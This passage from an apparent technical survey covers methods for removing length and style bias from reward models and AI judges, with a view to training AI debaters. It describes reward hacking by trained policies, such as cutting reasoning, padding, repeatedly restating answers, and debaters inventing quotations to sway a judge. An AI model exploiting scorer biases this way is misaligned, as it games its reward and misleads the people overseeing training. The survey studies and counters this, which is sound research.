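$$R'=R+\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)\sigma$$

*N* is the greatest length the trainer wants, and σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the reward. An answer of length *N* earns no bonus, and a nearly empty one earns a bonus of one standard deviation. With this bonus, the reward did not rise during training on general and technical questions. Training worked on the conversations, where answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but AI judges preferred these answers to those of a model trained without the length term only 44% of the time. Penalties that applied only above a length threshold led to similar failures.

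This is probably because these reward models had learned little apart from length. On general questions, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it predicted only 61.5% of held-out preferences. Changing the data sometimes worked better than penalizing length. Singhal and colleagues removed technical examples until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The model they then trained gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary trained model's answers 57% of the time. But the same change left the reward model for general questions barely better than chance, and in conversations it led to a win rate of only 44%.

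### Penalties and caps tuned by hand

Singhal and colleagues' penalty grows with the spread of the reward, even if that spread has nothing to do with length. *ODIN* points out that removing the correlation with length also requires the covariance of the two. If the trainer subtracts α for each token, the corrected reward is uncorrelated with length when

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

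where *L* is now the length of the answer. This value drifts during training.

*ODIN* therefore tested a range of values for the constant α when training Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. It used four values from 0.00005 to 0.001 for PPO and six from 0.000001 to 0.001 for ReMax. At the highest value, 100 extra tokens reduced the reward by 0.1, and at the lowest by 0.0001. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. Because GPT-4 itself favours longer answers, *ODIN* compared methods by the best score each reached at a given average length.

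The penalty improved that best score with both algorithms, so it did more than shorten the answers. It helped less than the team's own reward model, which has a separate output for length. The team attributes the difference partly to the penalty's form, because subtracting a fixed amount per token can only remove a linear relationship.

They also tested capped rewards. Some caps gave better scores at lengths close to the starting model's, but the right cap depended on the other settings. Without a cap, a stronger KL penalty held length down but also lowered the win score. With a cap, the KL penalty made little difference near the starting length. The cap also made PPO's own limit on the size of each update harder to tune, with settings of 0.1 and 0.4 both beating 0.2. The team found no simple rule for choosing these settings together.

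### Varying the strength of a fitted correction

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues estimated the length correction from data and then varied its strength. They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using an automatic checker that compared its final answers with known ones. At the same time, they trained a scoring model to predict whether the checker would accept a solution. (Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a critic, though it does not critique answers as a debater would.) After about 563,000 checked solutions, they froze the scoring model and continued training the Qwen model with the score as its only reward and no KL penalty.

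The scoring model scored a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, and about 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. But it gave higher scores to short solutions than to long ones with the same outcome.

With the raw score as the reward, the policy learned to raise its score by cutting out its reasoning, and its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score started 0.19 above the true share of correct solutions and rose to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 points after 100 steps and by 32 after 230. This run used an earlier version of both models and a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 5,120, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the later runs.

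Li and colleagues' correction holds correctness fixed, and its offset for each of the ten length groups *k* is

$$b_k=\tfrac12\left[(\bar v_{k,\text{correct}}-\bar v_{\text{correct}})+(\bar v_{k,\text{incorrect}}-\bar v_{\text{incorrect}})\right]$$

The terms are average scores. Suppose correct solutions average 0.85 overall but 0.70 in the longest group, and incorrect ones average 0.25 overall but 0.15 in the longest group. The offset for that group is then −0.125, and subtracting it raises every score in the group by 0.125. Correct solutions in the group still score 0.55 more than incorrect ones.

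To vary the strength of the length correction, Li and colleagues fitted a new offset curve to about 12,000 finished solutions, ranging from +0.108 for the shortest to −0.129 for the longest. One training run ignored the curve, one used all of it, and two followed it up to 2,828 or 3,558 tokens and then held the offset constant. They measured the strength of each correction across eight attempts at the same problem, dividing the spread of the length adjustment by the difference in score between correct and incorrect attempts, which was 0.256. At a strength of 56%, the length adjustment was a little over half as large as the reward for being right.

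| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The accuracies are for AIME 2026, a competition with 30 problems. The starting policy scored 21.2%, and ordinary training with the checker peaked at 25.0%.

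Responses became shorter with a weak correction and longer with a strong one. A straight line between the two middle runs predicts no change in length at a strength of about 20%, so some setting might have kept the length steady. However, the runs stopped at different points, and a setting that keeps the length steady over 150 steps may not do so over 300. The 16% run came closest to a steady length and was the only one to finish above the starting accuracy.

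Each accuracy figure comes from eight attempts at 30 problems, so the differences between the three lower peaks could easily be chance. Accuracy in the 56% run rose and fell by much more. Even after Li and colleagues adjusted for the luck in picking a run's best result, its peak was 25.7%, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the runs with a yes-or-no reward. The model in this run may have learned something useful before it deteriorated, but since length and accuracy rose together, the experiment cannot show whether longer reasoning caused the improvement.

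One likely reason for the lengthening is that the offsets average two different slopes. The raw score fell more steeply with length among correct solutions than among incorrect ones. The averaged correction is therefore too large for incorrect solutions, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more when it cannot solve a problem.

In the 56% run, the model used the space to restate its answer. Responses stated the answer an average of 1.8 times at the start, 4.1 times when accuracy peaked, and 68 times by step 250, when 91% of responses never finished their reasoning. A test for verbatim repetition would have missed this, since only about 1% of the text repeated earlier text word for word. The average raw score also stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy throughout the run. Across checkpoints, the correlation with held-out accuracy was −0.87 for restatement and −0.51 for length,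 so a trainer would have learned more from counting restatements than words.

Scoring each answer relative to other answers to the same question did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried this at 56% strength with a method like GRPO, a widely used algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average does not cancel the length adjustment, because answers to the same question differ in length. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, length can account for much of the remaining difference in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. More than 90% of this run's answers hit the length limit from step 150 onwards, compared with step 231 for the ordinary 56% run.

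### A yes-or-no reward

Li and colleagues' final method was the yes-or-no reward, which is 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Of the 512 solutions they used to fit the correction, 53.5% were correct, so they set the threshold at 0.5215 to give the same share a reward of 1. These rewards matched the checker's results on 93.4% of those solutions.

Three runs with this reward lasted 310 to 378 steps, and average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Their length correction had a strength of 91%, well above the 56% that had made responses much longer, so the steadier length came from the threshold rather than a milder correction. Most responses scored well above or below the threshold, so a change in length rarely changed their reward.

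Without the length correction, the threshold did not stop responses from getting shorter. In a run that rewarded any raw score above 0.6, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. This was probably because the raw score put some long but correct solutions below the threshold, so shortening them could still raise their reward from 0 to 1.

The three yes-or-no runs were more stable but peaked lower. Their best result on AIME 2026 was 26.2%, compared with 29.2% for the graded reward at full correction. After 300 steps, one of the yes-or-no runs averaged 41.1% across four tests, compared with 40.0% for the starting policy and 41.8% for the policy trained with the checker. The yes-or-no reward thus came close to ordinary training with the checker, but neither improved the policy much.

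The reward was also given to too many solutions. After 300 steps, the share of solutions rewarded was about 5 percentage points above the share that were correct. The share of correct solutions rose only from about 52% to 53% or 54%, so most of the increase in reward did not come from more correct solutions. The best threshold varied between 0.33 and 0.64 in the healthy runs, but Li and colleagues kept theirs at 0.52.

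They also trained a policy whose reward came from the checker for a random half of the solutions. The excess among the solutions the scoring model rewarded fell by about half, to 2.6 points. A debate trainer could do something similar by mixing in questions with known answers.

When Li and colleagues lowered the length limit to 4,096 tokens and refitted the offsets, short solutions still scored 0.049 higher than long ones with the same outcome, so they had to multiply the offsets by 1.7 to remove the difference. After that, the share of solutions rewarded averaged only 1.4 points above the share that were correct.

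A limit of 1,024 tokens made the scoring model unreliable. Fewer than 1% of solutions finished, and only 21% of the solutions that scored above the threshold were correct. Li and colleagues still trained a policy on the raw score at this limit. The policy's accuracy within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy with room to reason fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. A tight limit can therefore prevent padding and still damage training if the scoring model has rarely seen texts that short.

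### A length penalty with an AI judge

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, used a judge more like the one in a debate. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro listened to each clip, read the model's reasoning and decided whether it met up to five criteria, such as ruling out a particular wrong answer. The reward was

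$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,R_{\text{criteria}}+0.15\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{256}\right)$$

The first term gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. If the five criteria have equal weight, meeting one more of them adds 0.10, which offsets the length penalty on about 170 extra tokens. The model can therefore gain reward by writing more to meet a criterion, but it loses reward if it keeps writing afterwards.

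The length of the reasoning stayed within a narrow band over 400 steps when the reward included all three terms. It grew rapidly and erratically without the length penalty, and fell almost to zero with only the answer term. Nothing in the answer term favours short reasoning, so the fall is not evidence of a length bias in the scoring. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to answer without reasoning. Shorter speeches in debate training are likewise not enough to show that the length coefficient is too high.

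The effects on accuracy were much smaller. On three tests, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 77.2%, from 65.8% to 64.6% and from 65.9% to 65.2%. Raising its weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy by similar amounts, to 77.2%, 64.4% and 64.7%. The first two tests have 1,000 questions each, and chance alone could produce differences of this size. The penalty clearly controlled length, but the evidence that it made the answers more accurate is weak.

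### What would change in a debate

In debate, length should drift in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues' scoring model favoured short texts, so the policy wrote less without a correction and more with a strong one. Debate judges tend to favour long texts, so Bob should write more without a correction and less with one that is too strong. Singhal and colleagues' reward models also favoured long texts, and the models trained on them did write more.

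The percentages are unlikely to hold for debate. The effect of a wrong length coefficient depends on how well the judge separates good arguments from bad ones. Li and colleagues' scoring model learned to do this from hundreds of thousands of checked answers, but a debate judge has to decide questions whose answers nobody has checked. If it scores a sound objection to the Alaska trip only slightly higher than an unsound one, even a small error in the length correction could outweigh the difference.

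A debate judge can also be persuaded. Bob can invent a quotation from the lodge's website or accuse Alice of lying, and a length correction does not remove the advantage he gains from either. The policy in the 56% run produced restatements even though it had no opponent to beat and was not trying to persuade the scoring model. Debaters have more ways to exploit their judge, and a reason to look for them, since each is trying to win.

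A yes-or-no reward would also fail differently in debate than in single-model training, where it can reward more and more wrong answers. Exactly one side wins a debate, so any error in favour of Bob, the critic, lowers the reward of Alice, the proposer, by the same amount. A trainer could look for such errors by comparing Bob's win rate with Alice's error rate on questions with known answers. If Alice is right 60% of the time and Bob still wins 55% of the debates, he has beaten a correct answer in at least 15% of all debates.

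Finally, a yes-or-no reward can leave debaters with nothing to learn from. Methods that compare several attempts at the same question need the rewards to differ, which is why Yu and colleagues discard any criterion that all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. If Bob wins all eight debates about Alaska, a yes-or-no reward gives his best and worst critiques the same score, while a corrected probability still distinguishes them. Identical rewards would be a serious problem in runs like Kenton and colleagues' early ones without word limits, where the critic won almost every debate.

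## Reward models that score quality apart from length and format

The corrections so far adjust a score after a reward model or judge has produced it. Trainers can also change the scorer so that length and formatting affect the score less. The experiments in this section tested this approach on single answers written without an opponent.

### A quality head and a length head

The two-head design comes from *ODIN*. An ordinary reward model reads a question and an answer, turns them into a long list of numbers called a representation, and takes a weighted sum of those numbers as the score. The two-head model takes two weighted sums of the same representation *h*:

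$$Q=w_Q\cdot h,\qquad L=w_L\cdot h$$

*Q* is the quality head and *L* is the length head. During training, their sum has to predict which of two answers people preferred. With a plus sign for the preferred answer and a minus sign for the rejected one, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(Q_++L_+)-(Q_-+L_-)]}}$$

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with *Q* + *L* as the score. It cannot separate quality from length by itself, because raising one head and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. A correlation loss therefore pushes length into the length head:

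$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}}=|\rho(Q,\text{length})|-\rho(L,\text{length})$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's scores have zero correlation with length and the length head's scores have a correlation of 1. The team applied this loss separately to the preferred answers and the rejected ones, so the quality head can still score preferred answers higher as a group, although they are usually longer. The loss penalizes the quality head only if its scores rise or fall with length within either group.

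An orthogonality loss keeps the two sets of weights from overlapping:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}=|w_Q\cdot w_L|$$

When this is zero, moving the representation in the direction that raises the length score leaves the quality score unchanged. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would also remove its correlation with length and its overlap with the length head, but it would then give every answer the same score. To prevent this, the team normalized both sets of weights before computing the losses. The full training loss is

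$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda_L\left(\mathcal L_{\text{length}}^{+}+\mathcal L_{\text{length}}^{-}\right)+\lambda_O\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}$$

with both λs set to 1.

After training, the length head is discarded and the reward is *Q* alone. Length-controlled AlpacaEval similarly deletes the length term from its regression. In the earlier example, Bob led Alice by 0.62 in log-odds, of which 0.80 came from length. A two-head model that divided his lead correctly would put 0.80 in the length head and −0.18 in the quality head. The quality head alone would give him a 46% chance of winning.

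The team trained the model on 22,065 comparisons of chatbot answers. On held-out pairs, the quality head predicted people's choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its Pearson correlation with length was −0.03, and its rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008. By these measures, the method removed the influence of length with almost no loss of accuracy.

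The results look less good when the test pairs are split by which answer people preferred. Where people preferred the longer answer, the quality head agreed with them 82.4% of the time, against 86.8% for the ordinary model. Where they preferred the shorter one, it agreed 45.4% of the time, against 39.3% for the ordinary model. That is still below the 50% expected by chance, so the quality head usually scored the longer answer higher even when people preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of all the test pairs, while these figures imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73% and the ordinary model in about 78%.

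A correlation near zero is compatible with this because it is computed across answers to different questions. If answers to open-ended questions tend to be long and get low scores, that could cancel out a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. The quality head may also have learned to recognize detail, which people usually like, and so be wrong when people prefer the less detailed answer. In either case, accuracy within pairs is more relevant to debate than the overall correlation, since a debate judge always compares two texts about the same question.

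GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting model, which averaged 220 tokens. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, the best policy trained on the quality head had a higher win score than the best one trained on the ordinary reward model. This held for both PPO and ReMax, even though the runs with the ordinary model also used reward caps and length penalties and had a larger computing budget.

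Eight college students then compared answers from the quality head's best policies with answers from the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The policies were matched at three average lengths between about 220 and 265 tokens. The students preferred the quality head's policies at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. Their guidelines favored brevity and avoiding repetition, so the study partly tested for what the method was designed to produce. In one example, which asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9, the quality head's policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens, while the other policy used 69 and ended by offering further help.

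### Newer ways to take length out of the score

A Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, replaced the line with a learned curve. They first trained an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias. Then they trained a small network to predict the reward model's scores from answer length alone. Finally, they trained the reward model to predict people's preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternated between the two models, eight steps each, so that the curve could follow the bias as it changed.

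The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that was right for short answers would therefore be too high for long ones. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with the two-head design on 5,000 test conversations. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of them.

| Base model and method | Accuracy on all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
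|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two heads | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, two heads | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With the fitted curve, the Qwen reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs, close to the 58% for people. Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains on one kind of pair offset losses on the other. A trainer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to use any of these corrections.

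Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, went further and replaced correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{predicted preference};\,\text{question and answers})-\lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\,b)$$

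where *b* records which of the two answers is longer. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model. In practice, a small classifier looks at the difference between the two answers' representations and tries to tell which answer is longer, while the reward model learns representations that make this harder.

The method reduced the correlation between score and length on a standard benchmark from 0.533 to 0.468. Most of the correlation therefore remained, although the paper's title uses the word "eliminating". The small classifier may have missed information about length that the reward model's final layer could still use. Balancing lengths in the training data may not fix the problem either. The ordinary reward model learned to favour longer answers even though the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707,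 including the questions).

Other researchers changed the training pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, came closest to the padding experiment that would identify a judge's true length coefficient. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in 50,000 pairs in two ways. One changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, and the other kept the length but made the content worse. They counted a pair as biased if a reward model's choice between the two answers reversed in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten lengths. By this measure, 47% of pairs were biased.

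When the reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been cut to the same length, Kim and colleagues trained it to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer A to a version of equal length with worse content. The weakness of this method is that the label comes from the reward model's own choice at equal length, and no person checks that B is better.

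They tested their reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the much shorter answer. The ordinary three-billion-parameter model picked the preferred answer 25% of the time, their own version of the two-head design 46%, and their best model 51%. On RewardBench, a general test of picking the better of two answers, all three averaged between 49% and 51%, which is about chance. The best model's 51% on the Chatbot Arena pairs may therefore mean only that it had lost its bias towards length and was choosing at random.

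Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept the existing pairs but changed how much each counted in training. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents every answer in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the Normal ones, and the plainer style in the Hard ones. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

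For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how the reward model's loss on each part of the benchmark would change if that pair counted for more. They call these estimates susceptibilities. To get them, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and measured how the loss on the pair and the loss on the benchmark varied together. The new weight of pair *j* is

$$\text{weight}_j=1+\alpha\,(\hat\chi^{+}d\mu)_j$$

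where χ̂ is the table of susceptibilities, the plus sign marks its pseudo-inverse, *dμ* is the desired change in the losses, and α sets the strength. The main target was a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower one on Hard comparisons. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained the reward model again from the start.

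The next table compares the result with two corrections that need no retraining. The figures for both corrections come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). The first is an existing method that estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it. The second, introduced in that paper, edits the reward model's neurons.

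| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length effect subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neurons edited | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
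| FsfairX, neurons edited | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy ones by 14.0. Most of the accuracy lost on Easy comparisons had come from style bias. Subtracting the length effect removed almost all of GRM's bias but overcorrected FsfairX, which then did far better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

It can also be too strong for one subject and too weak for another. After the reweighting, Wang and colleagues' model was about 66% accurate on both Easy and Hard comparisons in general chat, but the 44-point gap between them on programming questions did not shrink. On requests that sound unsafe but deserve a full answer, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96% to 52%, because the model now often scored a short refusal above a correct long answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training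 pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal for an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Restoring it to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without lowering the gain on Hard comparisons.

The weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma models but much less well for a Llama model, which gained 2.8 points on Hard comparisons. The main reported gain is less surprising than it looks because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. On a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

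### Features other than length

A scorer that ignores length may still reward bold type or flattery. To test whether their method could remove such preferences, Li, Cheng and colleagues planted two in the training data. In 0.7% of the pairs, a response in bold type beat an identical response without it, and in another 1.4%, a list beat the same content as plain text. This was enough to make an ordinary reward model score the bold version higher 89% of the time and the list higher 92.5%. With their correction, the figures were 51% and 52%. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of RewardBench and fell on the other, from 98% to 93%.

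The researchers also put the phrase "Yes, you are right" in front of some answers. In one version of the data, the phrase appeared in 40% of the pairs, and in 70% of those it was on the preferred answer. They then added it to the worse answers in a test set. The ordinary model picked the better answer 82.6% of the time, and the corrected model did so 88.6% of the time. In all these tests, the researchers knew which feature to remove because they had planted it, whereas someone training AI debaters would have to find out what the judge responds to.

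Shinoda and colleagues adjust for five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with it across 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set those neurons to their median activity, as though every answer had a typical amount of each feature. They edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. The table shows that scores on RM-Bench changed little. The method avoided the overcorrection of the length-only method but left most of the bias in place.

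### Written criteria for a prompted judge

Most of the methods so far need access to a reward model's internals or training, and subtracting a length effect needs numerical scores. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed only the instructions to a general-purpose language model acting as judge. For each of 70 pairs of answers, a language model proposed criteria that might explain why people preferred one of them. If a judge using those criteria didn't pick the preferred answer, the model revised them. The researchers then selected about 60 criteria with as little overlap as possible and grouped them under five headings. The resulting rubric includes "Clarity" and "Conciseness".

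With these criteria, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen judge improved from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 86.9% to 88.3% on RM-Bench. These gains come from the whole set of criteria, so they do not show how much the conciseness criterion adds. A conciseness criterion also works like a length penalty with no preset size, because the judge decides how much conciseness counts in each case.

### Policies trained on the corrected scores

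Better results on a scoring benchmark did not reliably lead to better policies. Shinoda and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model that was right 96.6% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for FsfairX. Llama policies trained on the two models' choices had similar raw win rates, 49.6% and 49.7%. A balanced score on RM-Bench did not predict the better policy either. Subtracting the length effect made GRM almost neutral between plain and rich styles, and the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 39.8%. Editing neurons left most of GRM's bias in place, but the resulting policy had a higher rate, 41.9%.

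The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for policies trained on ordinary and corrected reward models. The opponents differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Correction and policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 62.2% | 61.7% → 67.3% | −31% |
| Fitted curve, Gemma2-9B | 57.4% → 59.5% | 59.8% → 61.6% | −29% |
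| Counterfactual pairs, OpenLLaMA-3B | 19.0% → 37.2% | 28.5% → 32.6% | −45% |
| Neurons edited (GRM), Llama-3-8B | 37.5% → 41.9% | 47.5% → 50.1% | Under +1% |

Editing neurons produced the second-largest gain in length-controlled win rate, without making answers shorter. The largest gain came from Kim and colleagues' reward models and is hard to explain, because those models scored close to chance on RewardBench. Shorter answers alone cannot account for it, since Kim and colleagues' version of the two-head design produced equally short answers but had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the model before reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Qwen, the two-head design did about as well as an ordinary reward model, at 58.9%. Both groups built their own versions of a rival's method and may not have tuned them as carefully as the original. Even so, the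 advantage reported for the two-head design in 2024 has not carried over well to their tests.

Most of these policies faced an easier test than debaters would. Zhao and colleagues, Shinoda and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used the scorer to label a fixed set of answers as better or worse, then trained on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no numerical reward during training. Because the scorer never grades the policy's new answers, the policy has little opportunity to learn the scorer's errors. *ODIN* and Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the scorer grades new answers throughout training. So did Li, Cheng and colleagues, whose Llama policy beat its starting model in 54.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with answers about 10% shorter. Its average over nine other tests rose by 3.4 points, but 2.6 of these came from a single trivia test,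 on which most of the rival methods also improved greatly.

Shinoda and colleagues found a possible sign that policies replace one stylistic feature with another. When they trained Gemma policies on GRM's choices, answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks with no correction, 0.66 with a length penalty, 0.62 with the length effect subtracted, and 0.49 with edited neurons. With FsfairX, the length-only corrections did not increase exclamation marks, so the effect may depend on the scorer or be due to chance.

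In the same experiments, a simple length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate for all four combinations of reward model and policy, but its raw win rate was always lower than with no correction. Shinoda and colleagues treat the lower raw rate as a drawback. Part of the drop must be one, but the raw rate also includes the AI judge's own preference for long answers, which the penalty was meant to stop rewarding.

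Written criteria produced the clearest gain under style control. On Arena-Hard, Xie and colleagues' Qwen policy, trained with such criteria, saw its win rate rise from 54.2% to 57.0% after style control, which suggests that its answers were plainer than the baseline's. The win rate of a policy trained on Skywork, a conventional reward model, fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. However, the Skywork figures come from another group's paper, and the two policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were nearly equal, at 42.2% and 41.5%.

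### What a two-head debate judge would need

To use the two-head design in debate, a trainer would need a reward model that reads a whole transcript. Scoring Alice's and Bob's texts separately would not work, because the value of Bob's objection depends on what Alice proposed and how she replied. The model could give each side a quality score *Q* and a style score *S*, and predict the winner from both:

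$$\text{log-odds that Bob wins}=(Q_{\text{Bob}}-Q_{\text{Alice}})+(S_{\text{Bob}}-S_{\text{Alice}})$$

Bob's reward would depend only on the difference in *Q*. The style heads would have to track more than length, because in Kenton and colleagues' runs Alice started using bold type and capital letters, which a length head would miss.

The reward model also needs labeled transcripts. If the labels are an existing judge's verdicts, the quality head will learn all of that judge's preferences except the ones assigned to the style heads. Li, Cheng and colleagues' planted examples suggest that a bias in 1% of the transcripts could be enough to produce a strong preference. If the labels instead record which side was right, the judge's biases matter less, but the transcripts must come from questions with known answers. The reward model may then learn to check Alice's solution directly and ignore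 the debate, which would not help with questions too hard for it to check.

The trainer should also compute the correlation loss separately for each role, because solutions are usually much longer than critiques. If it computes separate correlations for winning and losing critiques, as *ODIN* does for preferred and rejected answers, length would still earn some credit where it correlates with being right.

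Longer critiques that explain the problem better would still lose some credit, because the correlation loss would stop the quality head from favouring them. Zhao and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own method, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. Rewritten pairs could help. The trainer could pad Bob's critique without adding information and train the quality head to give both versions the same score. A version of the same length without the lodge's closing dates should score lower. This works best for the last speech of a debate, because if the trainer rewrites an earlier one, the other side's reply no longer fits it.

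As the debaters change, the trainer would also have to keep measuring the correlation on new transcripts and retrain the heads when it returns.

Many debate judges are prompted general-purpose language models, which have no reward heads to separate. A trainer could teach a two-head model to imitate such a judge's verdicts, but if that model output a score directly, it could not reason before deciding as the judge does. Editing neurons requires access to the judge's internals. It is also harder when the judge writes out its reasoning, because an argument's length can influence that reasoning long before the verdict.

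Written criteria are the easiest of these methods to apply to a prompted judge. A trainer could derive them from debates with known outcomes, which might yield a rule such as "credit an objection only if it identifies a specific error." The trainer can then use padded critiques to test whether the judge follows the rule. If padding still raises Bob's chance of winning, the trainer can estimate its effect on the log-odds and subtract it as before. If the criteria make the judge too strict about length, useful explanations will lower Bob's chance of winning, and the trainer should relax the criteria before training begins.

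## Preference objectives with a length term

A trainer can also correct for length in the objective that trains the policy, rather than in the judge or its verdicts. Most objectives of this kind are variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of winning and losing texts. The experiments with a length term all trained single models. One study trained debaters with a form of DPO, but without a length term.

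### How DPO learns from pairs

Suppose a trainer has two of Bob's critiques of the Alaska plan and the judge preferred one of them. Instead of first fitting a reward model to such pairs, as in RLHF, DPO trains Bob on them directly. As noted earlier, the best policy for a reward *r* multiplies each text's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Let Δ(*y*) be the amount by which training has changed a text's log-probability:

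$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r=\beta\,\Delta(y)+\beta\log Z$$

*Z* is the rescaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both critiques and cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. What remains, βΔ(*y*), is called the implicit reward. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the difference in implicit reward is

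$$u=\beta\left[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\right]$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training lowers this loss by making the winner more likely and the loser less likely than they were under the reference model. If the judge prefers long critiques, long critiques win more pairs, and Bob learns to write them.

### A cost for every token

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a cost of α per token to the RLHF objective:

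$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\left[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the text. The best policy now multiplies each text's original probability by exp((*r* − α|*y*|)/β). Solving for *r* as before leaves an extra α|*y*|, which does not cancel because the two texts differ in length. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[u+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\right]}}$$

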